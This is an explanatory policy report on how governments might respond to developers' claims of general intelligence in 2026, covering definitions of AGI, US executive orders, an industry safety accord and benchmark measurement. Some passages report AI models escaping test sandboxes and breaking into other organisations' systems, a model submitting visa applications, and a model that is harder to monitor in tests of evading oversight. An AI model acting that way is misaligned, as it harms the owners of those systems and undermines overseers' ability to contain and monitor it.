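# How AI regulation should respond when developers claim general intelligence

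## What does a claim of general intelligence assert, and which rules could it change?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, including reasoning, writing, planning and learning new things. This is a working definition, as no single definition is generally accepted. People mostly apply the term to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

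A capability claim is a developer's announcement of what its system can do or will soon do. Some of these claims are large enough that a government may wonder whether its rules still fit. To decide, the government first has to know what the developer has asserted, which is unusually hard to determine when the claim is about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The term AGI is ambiguous partly because of its history. In the 1990s it was used by a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines when most of the field had given up on the idea, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. They expected machines to reach the human level and then exceed it. Since then, people have confused two separate ideas, how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language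 models (systems that learn by predicting text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole Internet first. The two could agree on everything current models do and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

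### Three definitions and the policies they point to

In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on the company's website, defines it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economically valuable work. A system that answers any question better than people do yet needs supervision on a month-long project might meet this looser definition but not the Charter's.

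A cognitive definition compares a machine's abilities with those of a human mind and does not consider its economic value. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence. They exclude economic value because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

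The third definition is based on AI's effect on society. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

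Different definitions of AGI call for different policies. If AGI means outperforming people at most paid work, the relevant policies are unemployment insurance, taxation and retraining. If it means a mind like an educated adult's, a system that warrants concern may exist inside a company before anyone has lost a job, and the relevant policies are testing, security and control over access. A definition based on social effects can be met only once those effects have begun, so it could support a scheme to share out gains or losses but would be useless for preventing an accident.

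Sarma and colleagues similarly separate stages by time. A capability first exists, usually inside the developer. Then companies build it into products, and later still it affects productivity or national security. They think safety measures should respond to the first stage, while labour and education policy can respond to the last. No one knows how long the gaps between stages will be. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

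Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition used. He took a typical argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and judged it under several families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under a cognitive definition and under one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are out of date. But the verdicts differed because the definitions measure different things, and better models will not change that.

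### Five kinds of claim

Talk of AGI combines several kinds of statements that need quite different evidence. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its announcements and briefings contained at least four of the five kinds below.

The simplest claim of general intelligence is a label, "this is AGI". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Such a claim can't be false until the speaker defines AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised this objection, replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester quotes his reply in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just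 Barely Competent* but accepts the label under a looser definition of its own.

Nvidia and AI developers both stand to gain when a model is called AGI. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Astra trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) list valuation, market share, revenue and easier hiring as benefits to developers. These interests are a reason to want an independent opinion on the claim, though they don't make it wrong.

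A claim about a test score is much easier to disprove. Brockman also announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. Such a claim is false if an outsider runs the same test and gets a materially lower score, and misleading if the model had seen the answers in training. The developer gains a figure to compare with its rivals' scores. But a score can be accurate without showing that the model has general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra itself and saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation", but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to the Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

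Developers may also claim that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. By the company's standard, such a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. To refute this claim, skilled testers with full access and good tools would have to try hard to draw out the ability and fail. A half-hearted test proves little, because the model may have an ability that the testers didn't draw out.

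It is less clear here who gains. The rating had drawbacks for OpenAI, which slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An admission that costs the speaker money deserves more credence than a boast. But a warning about a model's power also advertises the model, and a restricted release lets the company choose who gets the advantage.

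Forecasts are claims about systems that do not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. A forecast that names an event and a date is false if the date passes without the event. Small changes in how the event is defined can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast that AGI is near helps a company raise money and helps anyone who wants regulation soon. A forecast could also trigger a commitment in OpenAI's Charter. The company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

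The last kind of claim is an assurance of safety. Brockman told reporters that the US government had looked at Astra before release and had not asked for changes. An assurance like this proves false if the model does something, in a test or in use, that the developer had implied it would not do. It can also be true but much weaker than it sounds. The Next Web pointed out that the review was voluntary and that the government had no approval to give or withhold. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The assurance gives the developer a smoother release and customers a reason to buy, and officials who took part in a review have some stake in its looking thorough. Testing cannot cover every future use, so even a good assurance applies only to the conditions tested.

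### The questions a claim could reopen

A government that takes any of these claims seriously has five things to settle.

- What do the rules regulate: the model, the company that builds it, or particular uses such as hiring and medicine?
- What triggers a duty? A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a legal duty into force, for example the amount of computation used in training, a test result, or an actual injury.
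- Which government acts: a state, a nation, a bloc such as the European Union, or several countries by agreement?
- Does approval come first, or may a developer release a model and answer for it afterwards?
- Who pays for harm, and does that person or company pay only if it was careless?

The kinds of claim affect these rules differently. A claim of a dangerous ability matters most for the trigger and for approval. A forecast may be a good reason to hire testers now, but it doesn't help decide whether today's model should be on sale. An assurance is an argument for allowing a release, so a regulator who accepts one has in effect approved the release.

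*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and bases its proposed rules on those properties. Developers of systems with all three would be liable for harm even if they had been careful (strict liability), and the most dangerous systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. More limited systems would face lighter rules. This definition is more useful to legislators than "human-level AI" because it names properties that someone could examine. However, it doesn't settle how much autonomy counts as high or who decides.

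### Why a label changes no rule by itself

A legal duty applies when the facts meet the condition in the law. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains that the definitions in a statute determine both what the law covers and what an agency has authority to do. If a law applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a developer's claim that its model is AGI doesn't affect whether the law covers that model. If a law does mention AGI, it has to define the term or a court has to, perhaps from the term's ordinary meaning. Coverage then depends on whether the model meets that definition, not on the developer's claim.

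The best-known apparent exception is a private contract. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights in OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, a history that Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The word alone was too vague for a business deal, and a 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, the revenue share would last until an independent expert panel verified the company's declaration of AGI. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the remaining payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. A little over four months later, Brockman said AGI had arrived, but on the public terms his statement changed none of those payments.

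Legislators could write AGI into a statute with a careful definition, but that definition might stop tracking what they care about. Even thresholds based on simpler quantities can go out of date quickly. In the 1990s the United States set its export-control threshold for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and then had to update it six times within a decade. A threshold at AGI might also come too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion may appear before AGI, however it is defined, and for the same reason Hendrycks and colleagues give several systems with such abilities separate names. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, recommends that people name the specific milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research.

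Narayanan and Kapoor write that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" and will have no implications for policymakers. They seem right that a bare label gives officials no reason to act, but it is doubtful that officials will ignore it. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in policy exercises in 2024 made dramatically different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An announcement can put AI at the top of a legislature's agenda without adding any facts about the model. It can also support opposite policies, since people who already wanted licensing will take it as a warning, while those who wanted to beat a foreign rival will take it as a reason not to restrict the developer.

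### No claim, an unverified claim, a verified claim

A regulator may face no claim of general intelligence, an unverified claim that the developer has made without independent confirmation, or a verified claim that someone independent of the developer has tested and confirmed. OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft treated the last two separately, with a declaration by the company followed by a separate decision by a panel.

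A company may have a capability that it has not claimed. New abilities usually exist inside a company first, and the company may have commercial or security reasons not to disclose them.

These situations also apply to individual claims rather than whole models, so a single release can put a regulator in more than one of them. When Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, but the "critical" cybersecurity rating was OpenAI's own classification. The AGI label could not yet be checked, because the people arguing about it had not agreed on what a checker should look for. A forecast remains unverified until its date arrives, however many experts share it.

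## How did governments respond to the AGI claims of 2026?

The United States arranged early access to frontier models three months before OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, mainly out of concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about it. Bessent and Powell did not need to decide whether Mythos was generally intelligent, because the risk to banks depended on whether it could find flaws in their software.

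### A review that companies may decline

On June 2, after a postponement in May, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The full text in the Federal Register does not use the term AGI or name any model. Most of it is about defending computer systems. Within 30 days, federal agencies had to give priority to protecting their own systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would look for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. The cybersecurity agency CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

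Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

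Earlier drafts of the executive order had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so officials may see it well before the public does. This early access helps a government that wants hospitals and utilities to repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. It is less useful for examining the model thoroughly, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer can offer fewer.

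The order gives officials no power to block a release, and it expressly bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The threshold depends on a test result, not on what a company announces. But the tests are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers take on no new duty when a model crosses the threshold.

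The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The administration had still not published the framework five weeks later. In an open letter to Trump on September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations (2026) asked for its release. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and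 open-source developers and help the large ones shape the rules in their own favour. They also pointed out that Congress was considering AI legislation without being able to see how the executive branch already reviewed models.

### The announcements about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a month after the framework became final. At the briefing, Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was less definite when discussing whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, saying "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios, which reported that Astra could eventually be seen that way. The Next Web, relying on the Washington Post, reported that he had told journalists the model qualified as AGI. An official could therefore have understood the claim as one executive's belief or as the company's conclusion, depending on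 the account.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term because people define it in different ways. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had no such reservations when he announced that AGI had arrived. Nvidia had a stake in the claim because its chips had trained Astra and 400,000 more were on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

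The government's review of Astra could not settle whether Brockman and Huang were right. The June order provides for tests of cyber capability, so a model could complete the process without anyone measuring how well it writes, plans or learns. The agencies may have added other tests to the framework, but they had not published it.

Brockman said the government had asked for no changes to Astra, which could mean several things. Officials may have tested it hard and been satisfied, had too little time, or seen no need for changes because OpenAI had already blocked the most advanced cyber functions in both versions it was releasing. It is also unclear from his remark whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers but doesn't require them to inform the public. The public had only OpenAI's unverified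 account of what the government thought.

### Models that left their test environments

Meanwhile, developers had been disclosing incidents that were much easier to interpret than the AGI label. In July OpenAI reported that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

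Regulators can learn more from incidents like these than from a developer calling its model AGI. A company whose systems a model entered can check the developer's account against its own records. The incidents also show that a risk exists, without anyone needing to define general intelligence. They are weaker evidence of how capable the models are, since a model may escape because its developer built the test environment badly. In that case the right response is better containment, which the developer would need whether or not its model was AGI.

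OpenAI gave further reason for concern when it called the decline in its ability to monitor Astra serious, though it said the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by examining signals inside the model as well as the reasoning it writes out. OpenAI acknowledged this problem on the same day its president spoke of an AGI era, so an official could have responded to either statement.

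### One day, a new word and an accord

On September 29, Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

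The executive order uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which also covers spam filters and route planners. Researchers use "super intelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but a mention of it in a federal document doesn't necessarily indicate how capable a system is. An executive order can't amend a statute, so laws that Congress has passed keep their existing wording.

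The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the government had adopted the term before deciding what it meant. The definition could matter more than the change of name, because an agency or legislature might copy it into a rule. A definition broad enough to replace "artificial intelligence" would cover almost every AI system and be useless for identifying the dangerous ones.

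The other document was a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats
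- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

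Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described the accord as a start and said it aimed to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as its makers intend, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

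A company could keep every promise in the accord without having its capability claims verified. The external auditor examines whether the company's controls work, not whether a model is as capable as the company says. The auditor's report goes to a board committee, and none of the four layers gives a government a role. The audits could still find serious faults, but whether officials or the public would hear of them depends on what the companies disclose.

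### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to lead the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

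The FTC's involvement may matter for the accord because the commission can already sue companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promises an audit and then doesn't arrange one may therefore risk a lawsuit, even though the promise was voluntary.

The Force first acted after an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and told AI developers to report incidents, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning was sterner than the accord, but it didn't give the Force the authority to fine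 a company or withdraw a model.

The September accord had no deadlines. In early December the White House published dates that the Force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026) gives these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
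| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The timetable makes the accord easier to enforce through publicity, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards in place, so the auditor may begin without settled standards to apply. The companies have promised only to aim for the date of the board meeting.

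### Has the voluntary review become an approval?

A voluntary review is in effect an approval requirement if developers believe they need the government's consent to release a model, even if no law requires it. A company that sells to federal agencies, or wants their help against foreign rivals, might not want to release a model over the NSA's objection. The June order also lets officials help choose which partners get a model first. The organisations that wrote to Trump on September 9 said early access gave the government a "power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

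The review is not an approval on paper, and Astra's release gives little reason to think it has become one in practice. OpenAI's delay followed its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities. According to Brockman, the government asked for no changes, so the release didn't test what would happen if it did. Clear evidence would be a developer that held back a model it wanted to release because officials objected, or one that released despite an objection and suffered for it. Neither happened with Astra. However, the framework and the exchanges under it remain secret, so an informal veto could exist without leaving public evidence.

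The European Union had no pre-release check, and the European Commission's legal powers to evaluate a model begin only once the model is on the market, The Next Web reported. American officials, by contrast, could see Astra before its release but had no power to stop it. Brockman's claim did not change either arrangement.

### What followed the label, and what followed incidents or tests?

The June order and the August framework came before Brockman's statement, so his claim can't have caused them. Both dealt with hacking, and coverage depended on a test result.

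The later steps are harder to explain because OpenAI made several announcements within days. On September 3, officials learned that its president believed AGI had arrived and that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Two days earlier, the company had confirmed the "critical" cyber rating. The Hugging Face breach was less than two months old. Any step taken that autumn came after all of these, so the order of events can't show which one mattered.

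The content of each step is a better guide than its date.

| Step | Evidence for the label | Evidence for incidents or tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June order and August framework | None, as both came before OpenAI's claim | The order covers cyber capability and relies on NSA tests |
| September order on "Super Intelligence" | It changes the term for AI and came 26 days after the claim | None in the reported provisions |
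| September accord | It uses the new term | It addresses models that enter systems in unintended ways, as several had done |
| Super Intelligence Force | Its name | Its first action followed the visa applications, and it told developers to report incidents |
| December deadlines | None | They carry out the accord |

The renaming order is the step most likely to have been influenced by talk of AGI, but the connection is uncertain. Trump chose a different term from Brockman's and applied it to AI in general, so he may just have preferred the sound of it. The order doesn't appear to be based on a finding about Astra or any other model.

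The accord was probably a response more to the incidents than to the AGI claims. A promise that models won't enter other systems is natural after several models had broken into such systems, but it would be an odd response to a claim that models are as intelligent as people. The other controls are weaker evidence, because companies and governments had been discussing audits and internal monitoring for years, and the signatories might have agreed to them in response to either the incidents or the claims.

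The AGI claim may still have affected the timing of the White House meeting. It gave AI a great deal of publicity in the preceding weeks and may have made company heads readier to attend or Trump readier to invite them. Public documents would show little of this, since nobody has to record why a meeting took place in September rather than December. The claim's effect on legal duties is easier to judge, because the review was voluntary both before and after September 3, and the accord added promises without penalties. Trump had resisted new safety rules before the announcement and kept asking companies to police themselves after it.

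The legal definition of super intelligence may help to separate the two influences. If the science adviser's draft defines it by comparing machines with people across a wide range of tasks, the AGI debate will have influenced the text of federal policy. If the draft defines it by particular abilities, such as breaking into protected systems, it will more closely resemble the June order.

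## Can general intelligence be measured?

A legal definition that compares machines with people needs a list of tasks and a pass mark. Researchers have proposed many such tests since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested seeing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, but they have not settled on one. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared GPT-6 Astra with the main proposals a week after the model's release. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), found no definition, test or threshold in Brockman's or Huang's statements, so anyone who wants to check their claim must first choose a measure.

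### Scoring a mind domain by domain

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) rates breadth and performance separately. It grades performance against skilled adults, so a system at their median is "competent" and one that beats 90% of them is "expert". The framework doesn't include a set of tests, so two people can accept its grades and still disagree about which grade a model should get.

A later DeepMind team tried to supply the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, producing outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

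Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system on ten faculties, using unpublished tasks and having an outside party audit both the tasks and the results. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. The researchers expect a system that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle with some real work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

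Even beating the median on all ten faculties is a demanding test, because half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty but far fewer people are above it on all of them. A system could therefore fail this test and still have more balanced abilities than most adults.

Nobody can run the full protocol yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so a model may have trained on the answers. They illustrate their method with hypothetical systems. They also leave out a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, though they consider these essential for decisions about releasing it.

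Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models in ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, with 100% meaning AGI. The domains overlap with DeepMind's faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues count mathematics, speed, and reading and writing as separate domains, and they split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving it. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, or 58% in an earlier version of the paper. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories.

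Both models are well behind Astra, so these totals are weak evidence about the systems in dispute now. The method is also limited because it excludes physical skills and its examples are in English. People grade the tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. That is reasonable in research, but a company whose legal duties depended on the total would have a strong incentive to hire its own grader.

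### One set of scores, several verdicts

Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in the last, storing new memories. If a law counts any model with an overall score of 80 or more as AGI, it must specify how to combine the ten scores.

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain and proposes a family of averages, the generalised means, that penalise weak spots. To calculate one, raise each of the ten scores s to a power p, take the average, and then raise the result to the power 1/p:

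M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, replaces it there. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | AGI at a pass mark of 80? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
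| Average with equal weights | (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 | 82 | Yes |
| Average with memory storage weighted at 20% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 | 74 | No |
| Generalised mean, p = 0 | tenth root of (90⁹ × 10) | 72 | No |
| Generalised mean, p = −1 | 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) | 50 | No |
| Weakest domain | lowest of the ten scores | 10 | No |

The model's abilities are the same in every row. Doubling the weight of one domain reverses the verdict, even with the same type of average. The choice of rule can also change how models rank. A second model that scores 70 in every domain gets 70 under all five rules, so it is 12 points behind the uneven model on the equal-weight average and 20 points ahead when p = −1.

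Fourati applied the same family of averages to the published scores for GPT-5, whose average fell from 58% at p = 1 to 16% at p = 0 and zero at p = −1. The 16% is a geometric mean, which would be zero if the score in any domain were zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using a number a thousand times larger, but still tiny, would have roughly doubled the result. His preferred summary, which averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He takes some support from GPT-5's similar results on a puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but the similarity is weak evidence because the scales are unrelated.

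None of these rules is neutral, because how much a weakness matters depends on what the system is for. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with a 90% total and no ability to store memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. A regulator who follows that advice loses the convenience of a single number but can see weaknesses that the total doesn't show.

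### Tests of what a system can get done

Other measures are based on tasks rather than a list of mental abilities. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Officials can understand the result, which is in minutes or hours, without any theory of intelligence. It is also relevant to the autonomy in OpenAI's Charter definition. But a system that can complete long programming tasks alone may not be able to negotiate a contract or look after a patient.

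Measures of this kind also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report came out seven months before Astra, so the half-hour figure does not show the limits of current models. Its finding that abilities were "jagged" may hold for longer. Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

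Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that an AI's intelligence is general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Such a varied list would make it hard for a developer to train a model just to pass the test. However, the test's objectivity depends on its judges, who would have to agree on what counts as Nobel-worthy. A model could also fail two tasks completely and still pass, so it could lack abilities that Fourati would consider essential.

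The AGI Society collected Astra's results on a wide range of benchmarks. The scores range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The spread suggests that Astra's abilities are uneven, but the percentages aren't on a common scale. For example, nobody can tell whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is above or below the human level without knowing how people score on it.

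The comparison has gaps, some of them important. Researchers had not tried Astra on several of the proposed tests, and for Turing's conversation test the society had to use evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI had also just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The society pointed out that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, while Astra only formalised and checked it. A system isn't general just because its developer's other systems have the abilities it lacks.

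OpenAI's GDPval test, a set of professional work tasks, comes closer to the company's Charter definition. EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra. It was therefore still unclear, nearly two months after Brockman's statement, whether the model met the Charter definition.

### How could one model score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark most closely tied to the Astra claim. It consists of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

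The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By July, the best score ARC Prize had verified was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize gave Astra two scores, both reported in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

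Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories to make room. The difference is a little like playing an unfamiliar game with a normal memory instead of only a notepad to show what happened on earlier turns.

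Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, more effort didn't always help. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with a little. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for retaining a model's reasoning and condensing its history. Its case is reasonable. The people who set the human baseline remembered their previous moves, so a model without its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will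 use. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all companies alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra fell well short of that. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. This seems right, because customers want to know what the product can do, while researchers comparing models need equal conditions.

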